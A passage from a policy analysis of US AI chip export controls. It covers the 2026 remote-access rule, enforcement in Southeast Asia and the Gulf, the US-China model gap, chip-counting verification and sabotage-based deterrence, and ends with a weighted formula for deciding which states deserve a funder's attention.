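or roughly 750, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With B200s, each with a TPP of 36,000, it is only about 330 chips. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta come to almost seven times the limit and Tencent's in Japan to 45 times. A data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites, because sites that share their workload count as one.

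If a data centre refuses to identify its customers or doesn't know who they are, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, so the seller must resolve the doubt or get a licence. This is probably the most important part of the rule, because without it a seller could protect itself by not asking who the customers are.

The obligation continues after the sale, so if the German data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, it needs American permission. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's publication to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19 November as the scheduled publication date, which would put the deadline at 17 February 2027.

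An exception applies to systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest items on a shopping site. This could help companies like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations, but it does not cover any system that generates text, pictures or software.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. A July 2025 Commerce Department draft of such a rule covered only Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. American-owned companies don't need this licence if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report on each shipment, so Oracle can still bring chips into Johor without it. But the remote-access part of the rule has no exemption for American companies, so Oracle would need a licence to keep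 renting more than the limit to ByteDance.

The rule has several weaknesses. It does little to stop small military users from renting chips, because the limit is far above the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory asked for in 2025. It applies only when chips are exported or change use abroad, so it does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States. Officials will also judge licences case by case, and they have not said what would persuade them to grant one.

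It may not survive a legal challenge either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority. The bill has not become law. A court could accept BIS's new argument that a prohibited change of use counts as a transfer of the chips, but a data centre with a valuable Chinese contract has good reason to challenge that argument in court.

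Some people would have preferred not to restrict the renting of chips to Chinese companies. By the Carnegie Endowment's summary, they argue that renting lets Washington see what those companies are doing, earns money for American cloud companies and gives the United States something to withhold later. The last argument is the strongest, because a government can cut off access to a rented chip but cannot take back one that it allowed China to buy. The argument about seeing what Chinese companies do is weaker outside the United States, where Washington often did not know who the customers were, though the new checks should help it find out more.

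### How Malaysia and Singapore enforce their own rules

Since July 2025, Malaysian law has required companies to get a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country. The government introduced the rule while Washington was considering restrictions on Malaysia. But enforcement has been slow. After months of investigation, the trade ministry still could not say whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had sent chips abroad. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that it had.

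In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, as The Vanguard USA reports. The electricity figures could be especially useful. Each advanced chip uses about 2 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so 50,000 working chips would need

50,000 × 2 kW = 100 megawatts

Hiding 50,000 missing chips would be much harder than hiding a few hundred, because a company that claimed to be running 50,000 would have to explain why it wasn't using the electricity they need.

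Singapore relies more on prosecution. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over the destination of AI servers, in a case involving $390 million in transactions. Tom's Hardware reports that the case had grown to five people and six companies by November 2026. The latest charges concern 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia International in 41 transactions. If each server held the usual eight chips, the servers contained about 7,300 chips in total. Prosecutors say the two buyers had reason to believe that the servers were linked to crimes by Aperia. No court had ruled on these charges.

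Singapore's reliance on fraud law makes chip exports harder to control, because prosecutors have to prove that someone lied to a supplier, whereas Malaysia only has to show that a company lacked a permit. Singapore has still brought a large case to court, while Malaysia's best-known investigation has not established what happened. Singapore could adopt a permit rule like Malaysia's, and Malaysia could follow Singapore by adding investigators.

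Neither country's measures restrict renting to Chinese companies, and both would lose business if they did. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, as the Carnegie Endowment reports, and much of the region's capacity is meant for Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Washington is trying to change these incentives. Officials considering licences for the five countries will take into account how well each controls exports and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Malaysia can probably keep most of its American investment by enforcing its permits well, but it may have to give up some of its Chinese contracts.

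### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states have cheap energy, plenty of money and governments that can approve a data centre quickly. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a plan for the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, gives these terms and puts the Saudi deals, made between companies, at more than $80 billion. If all the Emirati chips were B200s, a year's supply would be equivalent to

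500,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1.14 million H100s

which is more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the campus would have room for about 2.5 million chips, or five years of imports.

Approvals came slowly at first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. G42's allowance was 7 per cent of the yearly number in the plan for the Emirates.

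In July 2026 the United States went much further, announcing that the Emirati government and certain companies could receive AI chips without a licence (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). In return, the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match their domestic spending with investment in American data centres. BIS also lifted restrictions on support for Emirati drone programmes, so the change affects weapons as well as data centres.

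Other buyers in the Emirates still need a licence, but officials start from a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule on remote access applies to everyone there, including the approved companies. An Emirati data centre therefore cannot rent a Chinese company more than the 12-million limit without American permission. The July change did not cover Saudi Arabia, whose companies still need individual licences.

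American officials have worried for years about the Emirates' and Saudi Arabia's ties to China. G42 used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies until American pressure led it to remove the equipment and sell the stakes. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. The company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser, so a promise from G42 is close to a promise from the state. Saudi Arabia sells more oil to China than to any other country, and a fund belonging to its state oil company has invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Humain has said it will not buy Huawei's equipment.

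Smuggling chips out of a giant campus would be risky for a government that wants hundreds of thousands more chips each year. Egan is more concerned that Gulf states could eventually have more AI computing power than the United States, and recommends security measures and limits to prevent this. The Emirates could also gain influence over American developers that came to depend on its data centres. Washington has the most influence over the Emirates while the campus is still growing, because it can withhold new chips but would struggle to recover those already delivered.

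A more immediate problem is that data centres in the Gulf are exposed to attack, as the war with Iran showed. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at several Gulf states. Amazon reported in March that drones had hit two of its data centres in the Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. These were ordinary cloud facilities, but an AI campus is just as easy to find. Its cooling equipment and power lines are hard to protect, so a drone costing less than $300,000 could stop billions of dollars' worth of chips from working.

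Such an attack could also widen a war. OpenAI is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, and if it were training a leading model there, Washington might treat a strike on the site as an attack on its own AI programme. The Emirates can add air defences, and American developers can keep copies of their models elsewhere. BIS cited the Emirates' support for the American operation against Iran as one reason for the July upgrade, which gave the country easier access to chips. That support may also have given Iran more reason to attack the sites that house the chips.

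## Whether chip controls lower the risk of catastrophe

Chip controls could slow Chinese AI for years without changing the danger of nuclear war. Whether they lower the risk of catastrophe depends on how much delay they cause, which is easier to measure, and on what governments do with the time.

### How far behind China is

Chinese companies have far less computing power than their American rivals. Huawei's output for 2026 is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and Chinese companies own or rent a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of the estimated world supply. The gap between the two countries' best AI models is much smaller.

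Test scores are a poor guide to the size of the gap between American and Chinese models. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap at 2.7 per cent in April, although American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent in October on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. By late November the best American model had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one had 47, a gap of 28 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Scores are also close together when both models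 can answer most of the questions.

Estimates of the gap in months agree more closely. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI later put the gap between GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months.

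A single release can change how large the American lead over China in AI appears. When the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the model ranked third in the world that month and ninth by September. According to Tom's Hardware, the gap between the two countries could now grow to nine months.

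### How much of the gap the controls explain

Epoch AI's series starts after the first chip controls of October 2022, so it has no earlier data for comparison. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that in early 2025 American officials expected the effect of the controls to become clearer as Nvidia's Blackwell chips filled data centres outside China. In 2026 the model gap was still close to its average. This counts against the controls, but Chinese companies were renting and smuggling many of the chips they could not legally buy, so nobody has seen what a tight ban would do.

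Better software explains some of China's progress. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of the controls, looks at Tencent, whose published code contains clues to the chips it used. It concludes that Chinese companies still obtained banned chips and also trained leading models on weaker legal ones such as the H20. But American developers can use the same software techniques on far more chips.

A rough calculation shows how much delay a shortage of chips should cause. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power can match today's best model once methods have improved tenfold. At the slowest and fastest rates, that takes

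log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

log 10 ÷ log 60 ≈ 0.56 years, or about 7 months

The observed gap is near the short end. Either methods are improving very quickly, or Chinese developers are making up for missing chips in other ways.

One of those ways is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, and American companies have since made distillation harder. Their safeguards complicate the best recent evidence on the chip controls, which is a delay at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Z.ai missed its November target for a new flagship model partly because of these safeguards. The American rule on overseas data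 centres can hardly have caused most of that delay, since it took effect only on 19 November, but the rule may push the launch into 2027.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it prefers to rent chips abroad. A person familiar with its operations says the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This forecast comes from one insider, but it suggests that a control can have a large effect when a company has no substitute.

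### What a delay could buy

Bresnick calls export controls a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time. He would use the time to protect American forces from AI-assisted surveillance and to prepare them for manipulated data. This is a reasonable military argument, but it applies mainly to large systems. The weights of the biggest open models, the numbers that a model learns in training, take up about a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory asked for in 2025 have

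16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

of memory, enough to hold such a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes the related point that controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has. Once it publishes them, any army or armed group can keep a copy.

The argument about loss of control is that a longer lead leaves more time for testing. A country two years ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be well ahead, whereas one seven months ahead would use up nearly all of its lead. Scher and Thiergart describe a favourable case in which strong chip controls and good protection against theft let the US government regulate the most advanced AI at home, at least for a while, without fearing that someone will build it elsewhere.

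But American companies also race one another. OpenAI and Google both have models that rank between Anthropic's best and China's best, so a company that paused to test would lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. A national lead therefore gives companies time to be cautious only if the government makes them all slow down together. The Trump administration has chosen speed instead, so companies are more likely to use a longer lead to make AI more capable than to make it safer.

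### Checking an agreement by counting chips

Some people value the controls because they could make a later agreement easier to check. If the United States and China became frightened enough of advanced AI to ban training runs above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was not cheating. Barnett would start with the chips, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them and few factories can make them. He, Scher and Thiergart all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI.

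Each government would first declare where its AI chips were and who owned them. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and check a random sample, which need not be large. If 5 per cent of the chips at a big site were missing, the chance that a check of 60 would reveal it is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

whether the site was supposed to have ten thousand chips or a million. Cameras and guards would then make sure that no chips left. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is manageable because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

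Inspectors would next have to show that nobody was using the chips for a banned training run. Data centres would record what each chip did, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the recorded jobs to see whether the results matched. The purpose is to leave too few unexplained hours for a banned run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. If an H100 works at 40 per cent of its full speed, a run of that size takes

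10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 70 million hours of one chip's time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92 per cent of them.

Inspectors could also limit the wiring between chips, so that groups of 128 exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow connection to everything else. The groups could still run models that answer users' questions, because text is a small amount of data, but they could not be used together to train a large model.

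Inspections and cameras need no new technology, but chips that report their own location securely enough to satisfy a hostile government were at least two years away when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. Officials who enforce export controls need much the same tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls work only if officials can find out who is using a chip after its sale, and that the controls give them no way to do so. Nvidia's new tracking requirement is a start, though it is unclear whether the tracking would withstand tampering by a state.

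Controls make chips easier to count by keeping the industry concentrated. Belfield notes that each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. If fewer countries have chip plants and large data centres, fewer governments have to agree. Belfield would also reward countries that accept inspections by letting only them import the chips. Washington, however, refuses China the best American chips by default, whatever China does about safety, so Beijing cannot gain access to them by letting inspectors in.

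Bans on chip sales can also make counting harder, because smuggled chips leave no reliable records. If the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites are H100s in working order, they could finish the training run described above in

70 million ÷ 50,000 = 1,400 hours

or about two months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may also have made Chinese owners more secretive about their machines. Its database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing power, although it finds no clear sign that coverage has worsened.

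A future inspector could check an agreement most easily if Chinese companies rented chips in a few large, well-documented data centres abroad. Barnett recommends remote access over direct sales to small buyers for this reason, but the American rule of November 2026 restricts such renting. The need to check an agreement is therefore a better reason to control chipmaking machines than to ban the sale or rental of chips.

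Counting chips would not work forever. If the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model fell from 100,000 to 100, a small office could do the job. At the rates Barnett cites, that would take between

log 1,000 ÷ log 60 ≈ 1.7 years

and 6.3 years. He concludes that an agreement lasting more than a few months would have to restrict AI research as well, which is much harder to inspect than a building. He also admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before, under the American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles, but those inspectors were counting weapons that did not become easier to build every year.

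### How the controls could make things worse

Critics say export controls push China to build its own supply, which destroys the chokepoint the controls depend on. Rhodium Group found that American policymakers had accepted this trade-off by early 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that controls had hindered innovation at the affected firms, which increased their research spending and patents. However, patents don't measure chip production, and Huawei is still short of memory.

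Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began, so the controls can be only partly responsible for this effort. How much harm they do by encouraging it also depends on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, China will still depend on foreign technology, and the controls will slow its progress when that matters. If it takes twenty years, the United States will have given up its influence for a delay that came too early to be useful.

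The controls may also have affected the kind of AI China builds. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which the first rules allowed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that tighter limits may have raised the value of models that people can run and adapt on their own machines. Open models are the hardest to withdraw if they turn out to be dangerous. But Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models, and the paper does not measure how much the controls contributed.

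China can retaliate against chip controls, as it did by restricting mineral exports, but retaliation does little to raise the risk of nuclear war. It mainly makes the controls less stable, because the United States is tempted to give them up in exchange for Chinese rare-earth magnets.

A loss of trust would be more serious if it stopped talks on nuclear weapons and military AI, but the record so far does not show that it has. China suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024, but gave American arms sales to Taiwan as its reason. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear launches in November 2024, two years after the first chip controls. Trump and Xi held their Shenzhen summit three days after Washington released its rule on overseas data centres. Beijing complained about that rule, but its threats concerned trade.

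The controls could still make a good agreement harder to reach. Chip inspections would require China to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings. Jake Sullivan's remarks in 2022 gave Chinese leaders some reason to think the United States wants to hold China back permanently, and leaders who believe that will probably regard inspectors as spies.

### Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI

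In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let another build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, because whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. Rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and if every government expected this, none would try. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

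A state might begin the sabotage by secretly corrupting a rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and bomb them only as a last resort. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems develop better AI without human involvement. To make this safer, the proposal calls for governments to discuss their limits in advance, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

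MAIM is more like attacking another country's nuclear programme than like nuclear deterrence, because it relies on striking before the weapon exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM has an advantage over racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But if developers protected their projects so well that sabotage and cyberattacks failed, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side would need to be able to see and damage the other's work.

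Seeing the other side's work may be the hardest part. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling chips, mistaking this for a rush towards superintelligence, and attacking what is actually a national cloud service. The United States could also miss a real breakthrough that came from a better algorithm and needed few extra chips, just as DeepSeek's R1 surprised it. Each side would know that the other might strike first on bad information, which would give it a reason to strike even earlier.

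In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a country a few months ahead could gain such complete dominance, and they think governments may lack the foresight to act in time. David Abecassis argues that self-improving AI could take off within weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, object that a government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it might as well continue.

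Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most forecasts allow months or years for such a take-off. They say that even an unsuccessful threat would force a rival to spend money on protection and might steer it towards less risky methods. They also argue that any race to superintelligence would create a danger of mistakes and surprise attacks, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but open threats would not necessarily reduce that danger. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

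Two of these RAND critics, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have also proposed alternatives that would make sabotage less attractive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, rather than keeping AI projects vulnerable, so that a rival would gain less by attacking. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance.

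Chip controls affect this kind of deterrence in two opposing ways. Documented chips in large data centres are easier to monitor than scattered chips, so controls that keep chips concentrated would reduce the chance of a mistaken attack. But a country that cannot compete has more reason to sabotage the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja make this argument about Russia, and they think it might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing their models. The same reasoning would apply to China if the controls left it far behind.

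### The effect on each route to catastrophe

| Route | Likely effect of chip controls | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis that moves too fast | Little change, perhaps a small reduction | Weak: large decision-support systems need many chips, but nobody has measured the effect on crises |
| Loss of confidence in second-strike forces | Unclear, perhaps a small increase | Weak: mostly reasoning about what leaders would fear |
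| Cheap autonomous weapons | Almost none | Fairly strong: weapons recovered in Ukraine use cheap, widely sold chips |
| Loss of control over powerful AI | A reduction if governments use the delay for safety or an agreement, otherwise little | Moderate that tight controls cause delay, weak that anyone will use it well |
| War over the hardware | A small increase | Weak: China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the controls |

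The entry for crises is uncertain because a shortage of chips could lead the PLA to use either fewer decision-support systems or worse ones. Using fewer would probably be safer, but a worse system that officers trusted just as much would be more likely to misidentify an exercise as an attack. The controls also do nothing to prevent drones from starting a fight by accident or American software from misinterpreting Chinese actions.

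The controls may delay Chinese work on finding American second-strike submarines, which are already very hard to find, but they do not slow American work on finding China's mobile missiles. China's smaller arsenal already makes Beijing more nervous about a disarming strike. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, warns that there is a lot of hype about how far AI will change nuclear deterrence, so the real effect may be small. But Beijing may build more missiles or keep them on higher alert simply because it fears falling behind. Washington could reduce that fear without selling China any chips, for example by promising not to use AI-guided weapons against launchers that might carry nuclear warheads.

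## How to divide attention among states

A foundation may have money for only one new programme, and a minister may have time for only one foreign visit, so they have to choose among the states that affect military AI and its hardware. The choice depends partly on what a state can achieve without help from others, and partly on how likely its government is to change its mind.

### Denying alone and denying jointly

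A buyer can be denied a good only if every possible seller refuses to supply it. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's battery industry, concludes that a state has a chokepoint if it controls the only channel for an essential good, and that nobody has one if there are several channels. The second claim is slightly too strong, because several sellers can agree to refuse together.

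Only ASML makes EUV machines, so the Dutch government can deny them to China by itself. The German government could also stop a sale, because the machines need German mirrors and lasers. More generally, any state that makes an irreplaceable part of a product can block its sale, but if several states make rival versions of the product, any of them can undo the others' ban by selling its own.

Etching tools come in rival versions. CSET calculates that in 2024 American companies had 59 per cent of the world market for dry etching tools, Japanese companies 29 per cent and Chinese companies 11 per cent. Suppose that Chinese plants want 100 of these tools a year and buy them in roughly those proportions, and that any maker outside a ban can double its sales to them. If only the United States bans sales, the plants can still get

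(29 + 11) × 2 = 80 tools

If Japan joins the ban, they can get

11 × 2 = 22 tools

If Japan alone bans sales, American and Chinese makers could supply 140 tools, more than the plants would buy, so the ban removes none. An American ban alone removes 20 tools, and the two bans together remove 78. No company outside the Netherlands makes EUV machines, so a Dutch ban removes them all.

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. Each participant's share is the difference it makes when it joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. The United States removes 20 tools if it acts first and 78 if it acts second, while Japan removes none if it acts first and 58 if it acts second.

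United States: (20 + 78) ÷ 2 = 49

Japan: (0 + 58) ÷ 2 = 29

Japan therefore gets more than a third of the credit for a ban that it could do nothing to bring about alone. Efforts to influence Japan are worth most after the United States has acted and very little before then.

There is evidence of such leaks. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found in *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers earned more from Chinese customers as Washington imposed controls. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that China legally bought $38 billion of tools from the five leading suppliers, 66 per cent more than in 2022.

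Most of that increase, though, probably came from China stocking up, which raised sales for suppliers generally, rather than from a leak. Lam Research, an American company, earned 42 per cent of its 2024 revenue in China, almost the same as Tokyo Electron's 44 per cent. Sales to Chinese companies under American restrictions are better evidence of a leak. The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased those sales.

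A small rival can greatly weaken a chokepoint. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that a state with 95 per cent of a market has far more power than one with 85 per cent. They think a dominant state loses a disproportionate share of its power as a rival grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market. In the etching example, outsiders could supply 10 tools with 5 per cent of the market and 30 with 15 per cent.

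China's share of the dry etching market rose from about 2 to 11 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so the United States and Japan may already have lost much of their power over ordinary etching tools. But the economists' main example is banking, where a small alternative can do the same job, and market shares do not show whether Chinese tools are good enough for the most advanced chips.

A supplier state's importance depends on how long it would take to replace, as well as on its market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists stocks, the cost of switching, and the time needed to approve a new supplier or build a plant as relevant factors. Uncertainty about a ban can also create demand for substitutes that make the ban ineffective. According to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Export Curbs Backfire?* (2026),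 Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating tools from AMEC, China's leading maker of etching equipment, for their plants in China because they could not be sure of American supplies.

### A formula for comparing states

Charities often choose between problems by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one is, where tractable means that extra effort is likely to help. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, applies these tests to rivalry between great powers in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*. It considers tractability the biggest concern because states have strong reasons to compete.

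The same tests can compare states:

value of attention = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + w₃I₃ + w₄I₄ + w₅I₅) × C × R

Each w is the weight of one of the five routes to catastrophe, and the weights add up to 1. Each I is the state's influence on that route, from 0 to 10. C is the chance that a serious extra effort improves the state's policy within three years. R is the room left for more work, from 0 if others are already doing everything useful to 1 if nobody is doing anything.

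The numbers in the next table are rough, illustrative judgements based on each state's record. Readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| | Fast crisis | Second strike | Cheap weapons | Loss of control | War over hardware | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | | |
| United States | 9 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10% | 0.4 |
| China | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 5% | 0.6 |
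| Russia | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3% | 0.7 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0.8 |

For the United States, the sum over the routes is

0.30 × 9 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.10 × 6 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 = 8.85

and the value of attention is

8.85 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.354

or 35 after multiplying by 100 to make the scores easier to read.

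The United States gets a moderate C because a single official can change much of its policy, but companies and other governments are already lobbying hard for conflicting policies. Malaysia gets the highest C because it already has a permit rule for AI chips and mainly needs more inspectors to enforce it. Russia gets the lowest, although its government could resume exchanging data on warheads without a new treaty. Taiwan scores high on war over hardware because it can store more fuel and decide how provocative to be towards Beijing, even though China would decide whether to attack.

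### What changes when the weights change

People disagree about which route is most dangerous, so the table shows the scores under two other sets of weights, with ranks in brackets. Someone who worries mainly about nuclear escalation might give 0.50 to fast crises, 0.30 to second-strike forces, 0.10 to war over hardware and 0.05 to each of the others. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI might give that route 0.70, fast crises and war over hardware 0.10 each, and the remaining two 0.05 each.

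| | Starting weights | Towards nuclear escalation | Towards loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 (1) | 35 (1) | 38 (1) |
| China | 22 (2) | 21 (2) | 22 (3) |
| Taiwan | 19 (3) | 12 (4) | 23 (2) |
| Russia | 10 (4) | 15 (3) | 5 (6) |
| Netherlands | 7 (5) | 2 (5) | 15 (4) |
| Malaysia | 5 (6) | 1 (6) | 11 (5) |

The United States ranks first in every column because it has a lot of influence on every route. China stays near the top for the same reason, and the gap between it and Taiwan in the last column is too small to mean anything. Russia moves most, from third to last, because nearly all its influence comes from its nuclear weapons. The Dutch score is almost ten times higher in the last column than in the middle one, so a funder who has not decided how much to worry about losing control of AI cannot judge whether the Netherlands deserves any attention.

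The estimated chances of changing each state's policy are a more fragile part of the calculation than the weights. If the chance of changing American policy were 5 per cent instead of 10, the United States would score 18 with the starting weights and fall to third place. If the chance of changing Chinese policy were 9 per cent instead of 5, China would score 40 and come first. Nobody can tell a 5 per cent chance from a 9 per cent one in advance, so the ranking of the top three is a guess. Malaysia's low rank is more certain when nuclear escalation gets most of the weight, because no plausible chance of changing its policy would make up for its having almost no influence on escalation.

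Stanford University has published a ranking of countries by their strength in AI, and users can set the weights. Semafor's *Stanford names US the top AI ecosystem China follows* quotes a Stanford director as saying that the United States and China have always been far ahead of everyone else. But the ranking measures strength, and outsiders may be unable to influence a strong country.

The formula gives the value of the next piece of work, so it does not follow that all the money should go to the highest score. As more people work on a country, the room left there shrinks. If extra work on the United States lowered its R from 0.4 to 0.25, its score would be

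8.85 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 100 ≈ 22

which is the same as China's. After that, a funder should divide new money between the two.

The formula has two other weaknesses. It scores each state separately, although the etching example shows that one state's influence can depend on what another has already done. It also assumes that everyone knows which policy would be an improvement. Tighter chip controls may reduce the danger of losing control of AI while slightly raising the danger of war, so a campaign for them could have positive value on one route and negative value on another.

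### Rival views on which states come first

The major donor advisers do not appear to publish rankings of states. 80,000 Hours ranks problems and careers, and Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommends types of work, such as improving government capacity and coordinating the major players. But people in the field hold four main views on which governments should get the most attention.

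Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* advises donors to concentrate on the states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons, perhaps starting with talks between the United States and China. It recommends confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of tests, over a treaty banning the weapons. People mainly worried about losing control of AI often focus on the same two countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs.

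The best argument for focusing on the United States and China is that no limit on advanced AI can work if either country rejects it, while a deal between the two needs nobody else's consent. Matt Lerner writes in Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* that the organisation funded US–China dialogues on AI before Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The timing is consistent with the dialogues having helped, but neither leader gave up much by making the promise, so they might have made it anyway.

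In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht concedes that the focus on two countries seems obvious, but compares it to Rome's neglect of the provinces that supplied its recruits and goods. The comparison fits chips, which neither country can make without other countries, but not nuclear command, which each controls alone.

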